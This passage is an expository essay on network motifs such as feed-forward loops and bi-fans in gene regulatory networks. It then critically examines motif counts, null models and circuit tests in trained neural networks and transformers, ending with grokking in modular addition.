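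With an OR gate, either X or Y is enough to switch on Z. Z then switches on immediately, because X is already active. When X becomes inactive, the remaining Y keeps Z's gene on until Y decays to the threshold, which takes

T_off = (1/α) ln(Y_st/K)

The same three activating arrows now delay switching off, again by 30 minutes in the example. A 20-minute interruption in the signal has no effect on Z if Y has had time to build up beforehand.

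These formulas assume that a gene switches abruptly at its threshold, but real genes do not. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter of the online course Biocircuits, simulates the AND version with gradual responses. The delay becomes shorter but does not disappear.

### Measurements in bacteria

Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested the AND version in *E. coli*. The genes that let the bacterium use the sugar arabinose form such a loop, which responds to a signalling molecule called cAMP. The team suddenly added or removed cAMP and tracked gene expression with a fluorescent protein. They compared these genes with the ones for using another sugar, lactose. With a repressor chemically disabled, cAMP affected the lactose genes only through a direct path.

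The measurements reproduced in Biocircuits show the predicted delay when cAMP was added, but not when it was removed. After 22 minutes of cAMP, the lactose genes had reached 26% of their full level and the arabinose genes only 4%. The lactose genes came close to half their full level at 32 minutes, and the arabinose genes at 43. When the team removed cAMP, the two systems declined almost together, and both were slightly above 50% after about 32 minutes.

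The arabinose and lactose systems differ in more than the loop, so the comparison is not perfect. Kalir and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in 2005. They studied a loop with an OR gate that helps *E. coli* build its flagella, the filaments it swims with. As in an ablation of a neural network, they compared normal cells with cells that lacked one component, the gene for Y. Both kinds switched on at about the same time. But 77 minutes after the researchers cut off the input, expression was still at 90% in the normal cells and had fallen to 62% in the others. The normal cells took about an hour longer to fall below 70%.

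In an incoherent feed-forward loop, the two paths have opposite effects. For example, X may activate Z directly but also activate a repressor of Z. *E. coli* has such a loop in its galactose system, and *The incoherent feed forward loop accelerates the response time* (2006) found that the loop makes the galactose genes switch on faster. The effect disappeared in strains and conditions that disrupted the loop. The loop also behaved as predicted even though several feedback loops surround it, so at least some motifs can function inside a larger network.

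Each of these experiments covers one system in one species, so together they establish what a feed-forward loop can do but not what most of the loops in a network do. Each of a loop's three arrows can activate or repress, which gives eight types. According to *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*, the four coherent types can delay a response and the four incoherent types can accelerate one. In the counts that Biocircuits reproduces, the coherent type with three activating arrows makes up 46% of the loops in *E. coli* and 38% of those in yeast, while the most common incoherent type makes up 37% and 28%. So a biologist who finds a feed-forward loop, but doesn't yet know which arrows activate and which repress, can't tell whether to expect a delay or an acceleration.

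It is also uncertain whether the cell benefits from the delay, which filters out brief signals. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, published in 2026, still describes the delay's biological importance as a hypothesis.

### One wiring, many functions

The bi-fan, the other motif that *E. coli* and yeast share, has the same problem. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark modelled it in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function* (2006), using about 30 differential equations that describe each step from when a protein binds DNA to when new protein is made. They took four variants from published work on yeast, each with a different combination of activating and repressing connections. They made a fifth by changing the gate in the variant where every connection activates.

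With steady inputs and the same rate constants, one variant passed its two inputs straight through as outputs. The variant with four activating connections behaved as an AND gate, and the version with the changed gate behaved as an OR gate. The last two have identical diagrams, including the signs, but when only one input is on, the OR version turns its outputs on and the AND version leaves them off. One-hour pulses produced further differences in the size, steepness and timing of the responses.

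Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour, and that a list of a network's motifs is not enough to predict how the network works. That seems right if the list gives only the wiring. But the clearest contrast in their study comes from replacing an AND gate with an OR gate, and biologists can measure which gate a gene has. The study is therefore weaker evidence against a catalogue that also specifies each motif's gate and rate constants.

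Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, went through every possible three-gene circuit in a simple model to work out how much ambiguity the gates account for. Each gene is either on or off, so a circuit has eight possible states. Each gene has a rule that gives its next state for each of those eight, which makes 24 yes-or-no entries and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 circuits. These circuits have 104 different wirings, more than the usual 13, because genes may regulate themselves and some may have no connections.

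Payne and Wagner ran each circuit from all eight starting states. They defined a function as a starting state together with the fixed state in which the circuit ends, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 single functions. A circuit may also perform several functions, each from a different starting state. With these combinations included, there are 32,399 possible functions.

Every wiring could produce at least 12 functions, and the median was 994. The fully connected wiring could produce 28,990, but it had no main function, since none belonged to more than about 2% of the circuits. When the gates (the rules by which genes combine their inputs) are known as well as the wiring, the median falls from 994 to seven, excluding the third of circuits that never settle into a fixed state. Most of the ambiguity therefore comes from the gates, which the usual motif diagrams leave out.

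Conversely, 77% of the functions have more than one wiring that can produce them. For example, in a circuit that controls resistance to the antibiotic polymyxin B in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, one protein promotes the production of a connector, which directly activates a second protein. This is not an ordinary feed-forward loop, but *Evolution and Dynamics of Regulatory Architectures Controlling Polymyxin B Resistance* shows that it behaves much like one with an OR gate. That fits the analysis in *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs*, which traces the loop's main behaviours to the difference in delay between its two paths and the logic where they meet. Another circuit with a fast path, a slow path and a suitable gate can therefore behave the same way.

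Two features of the model limit what it can show about motifs. Payne and Wagner did not distinguish activating arrows from repressing ones, and they acknowledge that a finer classification could leave some wirings with fewer functions. The model also defines a function only by where a circuit starts and ends, so the delay measured in the arabinose experiment does not count as one. By this definition, the feed-forward loop has 64 functions, the same number as three unconnected genes. The count is evidence against inferring a circuit's end state from its wiring, but it is not evidence for or against the loop causing a delay.

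### More demands leave fewer wirings

The study's third main result is more encouraging for finding shared circuits. On average, 89% of the 104 wirings (about 93) can produce a given single function, but only 42% (about 44) can produce a given pair. As combinations grow beyond three functions, the share that only one wiring can produce quickly approaches 100%.

In the feed-forward loop, for example, X has no inputs, so it settles into a fixed state after one step. Y depends only on X, so it settles next, followed by Z. For any choice of gates, every starting state therefore leads to the same end state. The loop can produce any of the 64 single functions but no pair, because a pair requires two different end states. A circuit needs some form of feedback to reach different end states from different starting states.

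If a circuit has to meet several demands, two networks that face the same demands are more likely to have the same wiring. But biologists need to know all the demands, because knowing one function of a circuit rules out only about 11 of the 104 wirings on average.

### How broadly to define a function

Form predicts function better if one defines function more abstractly. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, went through the same 104 wirings but disregarded which particular genes were on or off. For each circuit they drew arrows from each of its eight states to the next, and kept only the shape of the drawing. A basin is a set of states that all lead to the same fixed state or the same repeating cycle. Ahnert and Fink measured how far a circuit divides its states among basins with the basin entropy

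S = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of the states that belong to basin i. If all eight states lead to the same place, S is zero. One circuit with a three-gene feedback loop has basins of 1, 1, 3 and 3 states, which gives an S of about 1.26. They also counted how many different cycle lengths each wiring can produce.

By these measures, a pattern's wiring strongly affects its behaviour. The feed-forward loop has an average entropy of zero and always ends in a fixed state, while the feedback loop has an average entropy of 0.364 and can produce cycles of four different lengths. Ahnert and Fink then compared these measures for the 13 usual patterns with the patterns' Z-scores in four real networks: the networks that control development in fruit flies and sea urchins, a signalling network in mammalian cells, and the worm's neurons. From one pattern to the next in the list, changes in Z-score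 correlated at −0.79 with changes in entropy and at −0.82 with changes in the number of cycle lengths, so over-represented patterns tended to have simpler behaviour.

This is a fair reply to the claim that form has no bearing on function, but the definition is too broad to pick out the feed-forward loop. Three genes in a chain also have an entropy of zero, as do three unconnected genes. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because all four networks belong to a single superfamily with similar profiles and so come closer to one observation than to four. Feedback loops may also be rare for other reasons, as Stivala and Lomi's simulations suggested for bacteria and yeast.

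### Starting from the function

Another approach is to choose a function and search for every wiring that can perform it. Ma and colleagues did this in 2009 for adaptation, in which a system responds to a change in its input and then returns to roughly its earlier level. For example, people stop noticing a new smell even though its source is still in the room.

Three proteins have nine possible connections, including those from a protein to itself. Each can activate, repress or be absent, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 wirings. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* counts 16,038 with some path from the input to the output. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* describes how Ma and colleagues tried 10,000 sets of rate constants for each of these, more than 160 million simulations in all. They required a sensitivity above 1 and a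 precision above 10. Roughly, if the input rises by 20%, the output has to change by more than 20% at first and then settle within 2% of where it began.

Only 395 wirings did this robustly, about 2.5% of those with a path from input to output. All of them contained either a negative feedback loop with a buffering protein or an incoherent feed-forward loop. A simplified version of the second mechanism has two equations, in which X activates Z directly and represses it through Y:

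dY/dt = aX − bY

dZ/dt = cX/Y − dZ

At steady state, Y equals aX/b. Substituting this into the second equation gives Z = bc/(ad), which does not depend on X. If X suddenly doubles, production of Z doubles at first because Y has not yet changed. Y then slowly doubles, and Z returns to its old level.

This works only because Y stays proportional to X and production of Z is inversely proportional to Y. If the repression were so weak that doubling Y barely affected production, Z would stay high. Lim, Lee and Tang (2013) note in their review of the search, *Design Principles of Regulatory Networks*, that both structures need particular ranges of parameters. These circuits therefore need one of the two structures to adapt, but having one is not sufficient.

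Mathematicians have since confirmed and extended the result. *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus* used a theorem to show that a circuit cannot adapt to a step up in its input without an incoherent feed-forward loop or negative feedback. In *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, Araujo and Liotta (2018) removed the restriction to three proteins and proved that every network capable of robust perfect adaptation consists of modules from just two classes. Their *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023) gave the structural requirements for adaptation in any collection of reacting molecules, and showed that every collection that meets them uses a form of integral control. Integral control, which engineers use in thermostats and cruise control, adds up a system's past error and keeps correcting until the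 error is gone.

The figures of 2.5% and 89% come from different models, so they can't be compared directly. Still, a circuit that adapts must both respond to a change and return to its earlier level, and the work on multiple functions suggests that fewer wirings should be able to do both. A biologist who has measured adaptation in a cell has good reason to look for one of the two structures. Finding one of the structures is much weaker evidence of adaptation. The galactose genes, for instance, have an incoherent feed-forward loop, but it makes them switch on faster.

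### Do related species keep the motifs?

If cells depend on motifs, one might expect evolution to preserve them better than other patterns. Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola tested this in *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs* (2005), using a baker's yeast network that combined gene regulation with protein interactions. They searched for the network's genes in four related yeasts, whose evolutionary distances from baker's yeast span a range comparable to that of all chordates, the group that includes every animal with a backbone. For each connected set of three genes, they measured how consistently the genes were present or absent together in the other species.

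The 481 instances of motifs did not differ significantly from the full set of 9,962 three-gene patterns in how well their genes were preserved (χ² = 4.454, p = 0.348). Randomly chosen sets of three genes gave a clearly different result, so the measure can detect differences. But it counts a trio as preserved if all three genes survive in another yeast, even if they no longer regulate one another. Finding no significant difference is also a weaker result than the team's conclusion that motifs are under no special evolutionary pressure.

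Their other findings are harder to dismiss. All but 4 of the 504 motif instances shared genes or connections with another instance. In the five well-studied pathways the team examined, the motifs contributed little to the accepted explanation of how the pathway works. The clearest case is the system that protects yeast from a wide range of drugs, which contains eight feed-forward loops. In all eight, X and Y are the genes *PDR1* and *PDR3*. *PDR1* regulates *PDR3* only weakly, the two respond to different signals, and they need not be active at the same time. Nobody has shown that they act together on their targets either. So although the genes are wired as feed-forward loops, the conditions for a delay are missing.

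Meshi, Shlomi and Ruppin (2007), in *Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns*, examined five yeast networks, each made up of the connections active under one condition, such as cell division or stress. They counted a pattern as functionally enriched if its genes shared biological roles more often than the genes in other patterns did. The feed-forward loop was over-represented in three of the five networks but functionally enriched in only one, and the two properties were not significantly associated (p = 0.28).

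Two other patterns were functionally enriched under outside stresses, and they consisted mostly of recently evolved genes. In those conditions, 96% of their instances contained three genes with no identifiable counterpart in the yeast's direct ancestors. A pattern can therefore be associated with a function without being old or over-represented. The test relies on shared roles, which are a crude sign of function. A loop could delay a response using three genes that databases classify differently. The study also had little chance of detecting a moderate association, because it had one over-represented pattern in only three networks.

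Over-represented patterns aren't consistently more important to the network as a whole, either. Goemann, Wingender and Potapov (2009), in *An approach to evaluate the topological significance of motifs and other patterns*, removed the connections of one pattern instance at a time and counted how many pairs of genes lost every path between them. In *E. coli*, removing a feed-forward loop disconnected 1.8% of the connected pairs on average, and removing a simple chain of three genes had a similar effect. In yeast, chains mattered more than feed-forward loops. The instances with the largest effects in *E. coli* all contained *flhDC*, a gene the bacterium needs to make flagella, and their importance seems to come more from that gene than from the shape of the pattern.

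Even a thorough test of motif conservation could miss a function that evolution keeps. A commentary in *Nature*, *Evolution: Different paths to the same end* (2006), discusses a gene-regulatory pathway in yeasts whose logical output stayed the same while its mechanism changed remarkably. If selection acts on the output, the wiring can change as long as the output doesn't. A lack of conservation therefore counts against the idea that cells need a particular motif, but it doesn't show that the motif is useless in the species that has it.

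### Independent origins and by-products

The best evolutionary evidence in favour of motifs comes from Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*. A motif might be common simply because a cell copied one ancestral circuit many times. They counted two circuits as relatives if the genes in every matching position were duplicates of each other, and then sorted the circuits into families. Their index of common ancestry is

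A = 1 − C/n

where n is the number of circuits and C is the number of families. It is zero if every circuit arose separately and close to 1 if they all descend from the same ancestor.

Yeast had 48 feed-forward loops in 44 families, so A was about 0.08. One family had five members, and the other 43 loops each had a separate origin. The 542 bi-fans fell into 435 families. Chance alone would give about 469 families because yeast has so many duplicate genes, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). In *E. coli*, none of the 11 feed-forward loops or 27 bi-fans was related to another of its kind. Conant and Wagner interpreted this as convergent evolution, like the separate origins of wings in birds and bats, and considered it strong evidence that the circuits have an optimal design. They suggested that the circuits might come out much the same if evolution ran again.

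The evidence for separate origins is good, but separate origins are doubtful evidence of optimal design. A process that keeps producing loops without selection would also give them separate origins. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues showed a year later that preferential attachment, with arrows from older nodes to newer ones, is such a process.

Gene duplication may also produce common motifs. *Convergent Evolutionary Paths in Biological and Technological Networks* illustrates how they can grow from a very simple graph just by copying genes and adding connections. For instance, if we start with X → Z, copying Z along with its regulation gives a fork. Copying X then gives a bi-fan, and adding an arrow from X to its copy turns the bi-fan into two overlapping feed-forward loops. Conant and Wagner looked for copies of whole circuits, so they would not have detected duplicated genes within a single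 circuit.

It is unclear how much duplication contributes in practice. *Copies key for gene networks* reports Teichmann and Babu's estimate that duplication and later divergence could explain up to 90% of the interactions in gene networks. However, Conant and Wagner found that a regulatory gene was not significantly more likely to belong to a given type of circuit if its duplicate did. For feed-forward loops in yeast, the probability was 42% if the duplicate belonged to one and 38% for regulatory genes in general. This suggests that genes gain and lose connections quickly after duplication, so copying alone would not preserve a motif for long.

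Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde have argued since 2006 that motifs may be by-products of the way genomes grow. They compare motifs to spandrels, the surfaces between neighbouring arches, which builders often decorated. *The Spandrels of Ecological Architecture* explains that an observer may mistake these elaborate surfaces for a key part of the design, although they result mainly from the arches. In *Evolving complexity* (2019), Solé and Valverde extend the argument to cells, software and ecological networks, and urge biologists to reconsider whether selection is the main force that shapes networks.

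A feed-forward loop that arose as a by-product of duplication could still delay a response as well as any other, and selection might then preserve it. Solé and Valverde's argument therefore doesn't cast doubt on the arabinose and flagella experiments, but it does undermine the reasoning that evolution must have favoured loops because there are so many of them. Nobody has yet shown that selection explains the excess of feed-forward loops or bi-fans as a class, and the evidence from related yeasts gives little reason to expect that it does.

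### What biologists can still use

Biologists still have a set of mechanisms that they understand and have tested, at least in a few cells. These include the feed-forward loops and circuits in which a gene regulates itself. Lim and colleagues associate positive feedback with switches with memory, and negative feedback with faster responses and resistance to noise. Researchers have built synthetic circuits of both kinds in living cells, and the circuits behaved as expected. This is stronger evidence about function than any count of how often a pattern occurs, because the researchers chose the wiring and could observe what it did.

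Lim and colleagues propose collecting such mechanisms in a "design table" that would list the circuits capable of each function. They also warn that a common pattern may be a historical accident, and that a whole cluster of related wirings may perform the same function. Such a table avoids the weakest step in the original argument for motifs, which is inferring a pattern's function from its frequency. It can include rare circuits that work and leave out common patterns that have no particular function.

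A catalogue entry for the coherent feed-forward loop would have to specify the signs of the three connections, the gate, Y's threshold and how long Y lasts. It would also need a check that X and Y respond to the same signal and act together on Z. The eight loops in yeast's drug-resistance system match the wiring but would fail that check.

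## Counting wiring patterns in trained neural networks

Biologists had to infer which genes act on which, whereas the file that stores a neural network lists every connection and its strength. But in a standard layer, each unit is connected to every unit in the previous layer, so a diagram of all the connections looks the same before and after training. Before counting patterns, researchers therefore have to decide which connections are strong enough to include, and their results depend on that choice as well as on the null model.

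### Counts in small networks

In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zambra, Maritan and Testolin looked for motifs in small classifiers. Their main network had 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and 4 outputs, for a total of 860 weights. They trained it on two artificial datasets, one with a tree-like structure and one made of separate clusters, starting from three kinds of random weights. They then removed the weights near zero and compared the four- and five-node patterns among the remaining connections with those in randomised networks.

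The cut-off removed most of the network's connections. In the preprint of the same study, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) fitted a bell curve to the weights and discarded those where the curve was at least 55% of its peak height. If the weights follow the curve exactly, this removes those within about 1.1 standard deviations of the mean, or 73% of the connections.

The four-node results were very similar across both datasets and all three kinds of starting weights, and a larger network trained on handwritten digits had matching motifs. Several of the common motifs also occur in the networks that carry signals inside cells. Zambra and colleagues suggested that both kinds of network might process information with similar structures.

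However, two of the three kinds of starting weights produced a marked motif profile before any training. According to the preprint, the two patterns that stood out in these networks were the same two that stood out after training. An untrained network is already random, so if its Z-scores are far from zero, the randomised networks must differ from it in something other than learning. The difference may lie in the layers or in the effect of the cut-off, because one of the starting schemes gives smaller layers larger weights. In the main network, the last set of weights would be nearly twice as spread out as the first, so a single cut-off would keep a larger share of the connections near the output.

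Zambra and colleagues raised this problem themselves, warning that some of the motifs might come from an "unavoidable initial imprinting due to the topology of the model" and have no critical role in processing information. To check, they proposed starting networks with an excess of the rare patterns and seeing whether training removed it. They also found that networks with more marked starting profiles learned faster, and suggested that the motifs helped. But those networks also started with larger weights, which could by themselves explain the faster learning.

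In *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2024) trained 350 networks with the same design but different random starting weights to work out the forces a simulated hawkmoth needs to control its flight. They repeatedly removed the weakest connections and retrained the networks until 98% of the connections were gone. As a null model, they compared each network with 1,000 random ones that had the same layers, with the same number of units and connections in each.

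The 350 networks had similar profiles. On average, every pattern's count was more than about 10 standard deviations from the count expected by chance. Chains were rarer than expected, while the other patterns, including the bi-fan and the bi-parallel, were more common.

This null model doesn't preserve degrees, which completely determine the counts of three-unit patterns in these networks. Arrows join only neighbouring layers, so the only possible three-unit patterns are forks, chains and pairs of units that act on a third. As in the gene networks, the degrees fix the number of forks and of pairs that act on one unit. They also fix the number of chains, because the number passing through a unit is its incoming connections multiplied by its outgoing ones. A null model that preserved both layers and degrees would therefore always give the real count, and no three-unit pattern could be a motif.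 The large Z-scores for these patterns show that pruning left some units with many more connections than others. The shortage of chains shows that units with many inputs tended to have few outputs.

The bi-fan, the bi-parallel and the four-unit chain could still differ from chance once the degrees are fixed, but Zahn and colleagues didn't test that. All 350 networks had the same task, design and pruning method, so we can't tell from their similarity which of these produced the profile. Zahn and colleagues suggest pruning connections at random for comparison, which would help separate the effect of the pruning rule from that of training.

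### Choosing the wiring in advance

Researchers can also fix a network's wiring and see what it learns. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, did this for every possible wiring of three or four neurons. In these networks, the input sets the neurons' starting states, the neurons update one another three times, and a separate neuron reads the result. With four neurons, there are 4,096 wirings and 65,536 yes-or-no functions of the input. The researchers trained each wiring on each function from ten random starts and counted a success if any run got every input right.

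Most wirings could compute only a few functions perfectly. Wirings with cycles of two or three neurons did much better and were often the simplest that could compute a given function. Some did better than wirings with more connections.

Incoherent feed-forward loops may help too. *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 882,000 three-node motifs to see how coherent and incoherent ones affect a network's performance. In an account of the work from KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, Zhang says networks with more incoherent loops stayed noticeably more stable on noisy data.

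Both studies are evidence that wiring affects what a network can learn, but they don't show that ordinary training produces the useful wirings. In many designs it can't. For example, the networks Zambra and Zahn studied have no cycles because their connections only run forwards, and no feed-forward loops because no connection skips a layer.

### Why transformers are full of feed-forward loops

In a transformer, arrows can skip layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the shared running vector, and every later layer reads from that stream. Suppose feature X writes an amount x along direction d_X, and a later feature Y writes an amount y along d_Y. If a still later feature Z reads the stream along direction e_Z, its input is

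e_Z · (r + x d_X + y d_Y) = e_Z · r + x(e_Z · d_X) + y(e_Z · d_Y)

where r is everything else in the stream. The middle term is a direct arrow from X to Z. It disappears only if Z's reading direction is exactly perpendicular to X's writing direction, which is very unlikely unless something in training makes it so. If X also affects Y, the three features form a feed-forward loop.

Attribution graphs also have this structure. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic build them by replacing part of the model with sparse features and holding the attention pattern fixed for the prompt. The arrow from one feature to another then sums the effects of all direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the attention heads. A feature can receive arrows from any earlier layer, at its own token or an earlier one.

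One example is a prompt that asks for the initials of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt already includes the N, so the model only needs to add "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" activate features for saying D, which activate features for saying "DAG", which promote the answer. Each of these groups also has a direct arrow to the answer, so the graph contains several feed-forward loops. Anthropic researchers saw the same arrangement in graphs of a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared it to the coherent feed-forward loop in biology. They noticed it by inspection and did not test whether it occurs more often than in a null model.

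The comparison correctly describes the wiring, but the loop's known function doesn't carry over. In bacteria, the loop delays a response because protein Y takes time to build up. A transformer computes each feature once per token, so nothing builds up. The same wiring can also act as different gates. Suppose Z becomes active when its input reaches 1. If X and Y each contribute 0.6, Z needs both, as with an AND gate. If each contributes 1.2, either is enough.

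### What a fair count would hold fixed

Consider a graph with 69 nodes in a fixed order and 876 arrows, all pointing forwards. There are 69 × 68 / 2 = 2,346 pairs of nodes, so the share of pairs with an arrow is 876/2,346, or about 0.37. Any three nodes form a feed-forward loop if all three pairs have an arrow. There are 52,394 sets of three, so if the arrows are placed at random the expected number of loops is

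52,394 × 0.373³ ≈ 2,700

A researcher who found 2,700 loops in such a graph would therefore have found nothing unusual. The expected number changes if the null model holds something else fixed:

| What the random graphs keep | Expected feed-forward loops |
|---|---|
| 876 connected pairs, with arrows in either direction | about 2,050 |
| the same, with every arrow pointing to a later node | about 2,730 |
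| the same, with every arrow also pointing to a later token | about 3,640 |

In the first row, a quarter of the triangles are feedback loops, as in the geometric model of the worm, with a standard deviation of about 40 loops. A graph with random forward arrows would therefore have a Z-score of about 17 against that null model, even though its only structure is the ordering of its nodes.

The third row assumes that every node is at a different token and that token order is unrelated to layer order. Under these assumptions, only half of the pairs of nodes can have an arrow, and only one in six sets of three nodes can form a loop. But the same 876 arrows fill 75% of the permitted pairs, so there are more loops. Real graphs have many nodes at the same token, and the effect of position depends on how the nodes are arranged.

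An unreviewed forum post reported an average Z of 25.7 for the feed-forward loop in a count of three-node patterns across 99 attribution graphs. The random graphs used for comparison were supposed to preserve both the node degrees and the forward direction of the arrows. Yet the post also reported that patterns with mutual pairs, in which two nodes point to each other, were about 15 to 17 standard deviations rarer than in the random graphs. If all the arrows in the random graphs had pointed forwards, those graphs would have had no mutual pairs either, and Z would have been undefined. The random graphs therefore seem to have included backward arrows, in which case some of the reported excess of feed-forward loops comes from layer order alone.

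A fair null model would have to keep the order of layers and tokens. It would also have to keep the number of arrows entering and leaving each node, because some features affect much of the graph. It could do both by swapping the ends of two arrows only when the transformer allows both new arrows.

Pruning is harder to reproduce. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the answer, and then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves one arrow in 500. They chose the thresholds by hand to make the graphs manageable, and describe them as arbitrary. A node's influence includes its direct effect on the answer and its effects through other nodes, so nodes with several routes to the answer are more likely to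 survive. Pruning could therefore create an excess of loops even if the full graph had no such excess. To allow for this, researchers could shuffle the full graph, prune the real and shuffled versions by the same rule, and compare the counts.

The word "coherent" needs a null model of its own. If a share q of the arrows is positive and the signs are otherwise random, the expected share of coherent loops is

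(1 + (2q − 1)³) / 2

If signs were assigned to the arrows at random, an average of 50% of loops would be coherent when half the arrows are positive, and 61% when 80% are. So if most loops in a graph are coherent, the reason may only be that most of its arrows are positive.

I have seen no count that meets all these conditions.

### Comparing trained networks with random ones

The same problem arises when researchers study features instead of wiring patterns. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, extracted 16,384 features per layer from two small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and linked the features that tended to be active together over a million tokens of text. The resulting networks had hubs, communities and short paths between nodes, with values close to those measured in the brain's cortex. Deng and Jin suggest that learning to predict text pushes a model towards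 this organisation. But words occur in clusters, and a few are extremely common, so the text itself could produce some of this structure. Running the analysis on a Gemma model with random weights would show how much of the structure depends on training.

Heap and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models and of transformers with random weights. They then used a language model to describe each feature and automatically tested how well the description predicted when the feature would be active. Features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and the usual measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar.

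The word "Paris" enters a random transformer as the same vector each time, and the residual stream carries that vector into later layers. An autoencoder can find it there, and "active on the word Paris" accurately describes the resulting feature. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure already present in the text.

Their result undermines the use of a high score as evidence that the model learned the feature. A trained model could still have many features that no random model has, and an average score over all features could hide them. This matters for a catalogue because a feature that responds to a single word would recur in almost any model that processes the same words, trained or not.

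Méloux and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity. A scan tests thousands of small regions at once, so some will seem active by chance, just as some patterns will seem significant by chance in a search for large motifs. The apparent activity disappeared once the neuroscientists corrected for the number of tests.

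Méloux and colleagues argue that several interpretability methods, including some based on interventions, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. That seems right, but a random network is a fairly weak comparison. A circuit that is absent before training might form in any network trained on text, regardless of the behaviour the researcher wants to explain, so a model trained on a different task would be a stricter comparison.

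### Testing a circuit against other circuits

Shi and colleagues (2024) developed formal tests for individual circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Ameisen and colleagues summarise the criteria as whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. The strictest tests compare the circuit with the whole model. For example, if the two are equally good at a task, each should do better than the other on about half of the inputs. More lenient tests compare the circuit with randomly chosen circuits.

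The tests covered six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which were built into a model by hand, met the criteria. This is a useful check on the tests, since they should not reject a circuit known to be correct. The circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

Random circuits are a weak null model for the same reason that uniformly scattered arrows are in a gene network. A random selection of connections may not link the input to the output, so almost any working circuit will beat it. The comparison is also unfair if researchers found the circuit by searching. The best of 1,000 random circuits beats the other 999 by definition, and a search algorithm may consider far more than 1,000. A fairer test would run the same search on a network with random weights, or for a behaviour the model doesn't have, and measure how good the resulting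 circuit is.

The scores also depend on how researchers remove, or ablate, the rest of the model. They can set the other components to zero, replace them with their average values, or copy in values from another prompt. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that seemingly minor changes in the method can greatly alter measures of how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Two laboratories could therefore test the same circuit in the same model and disagree about whether it passes, so a catalogue entry would have to include the ablation method along with the score.

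## Controlled experiments: many small networks trained on one task

Small networks trained on arithmetic give the cleanest test of whether separate training runs produce the same circuit. Researchers know the task exactly, so they can run a network on every possible input and work out in advance which algorithms would give the right answers. They can also read every weight and train hundreds of networks that differ only in random seed. Failing to find shared circuits even under these conditions would be a reason to doubt that larger models share them.

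Most of this work uses modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it starts with no information about which numbers are close together.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. The networks soon got every training pair right but failed on the rest. Their accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. A network that has grokked must do more than look up memorised answers, because it is right about pairs it never saw.

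### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out how these networks add. The network first places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The later layers multiply these values to get functions of a + b. With w short for 2πk/p:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

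sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins. Apart from a weight on each frequency, the score is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over the frequencies the network uses. Suppose p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 together | All three |
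|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

With only the frequency k = 1, the right answer leads by just 0.38. Adding a second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, and adding a third raises it to 3.5. With p = 113, any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, so a small error could change the result.

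The main network in the study used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula with those five explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the formula's values, the error on unseen pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the others improved it slightly. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked a circuit forming. The circuit for addition grows gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs is still poor, and accuracy jumps later, as training removes the memorised answers.

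### The clock and the pizza

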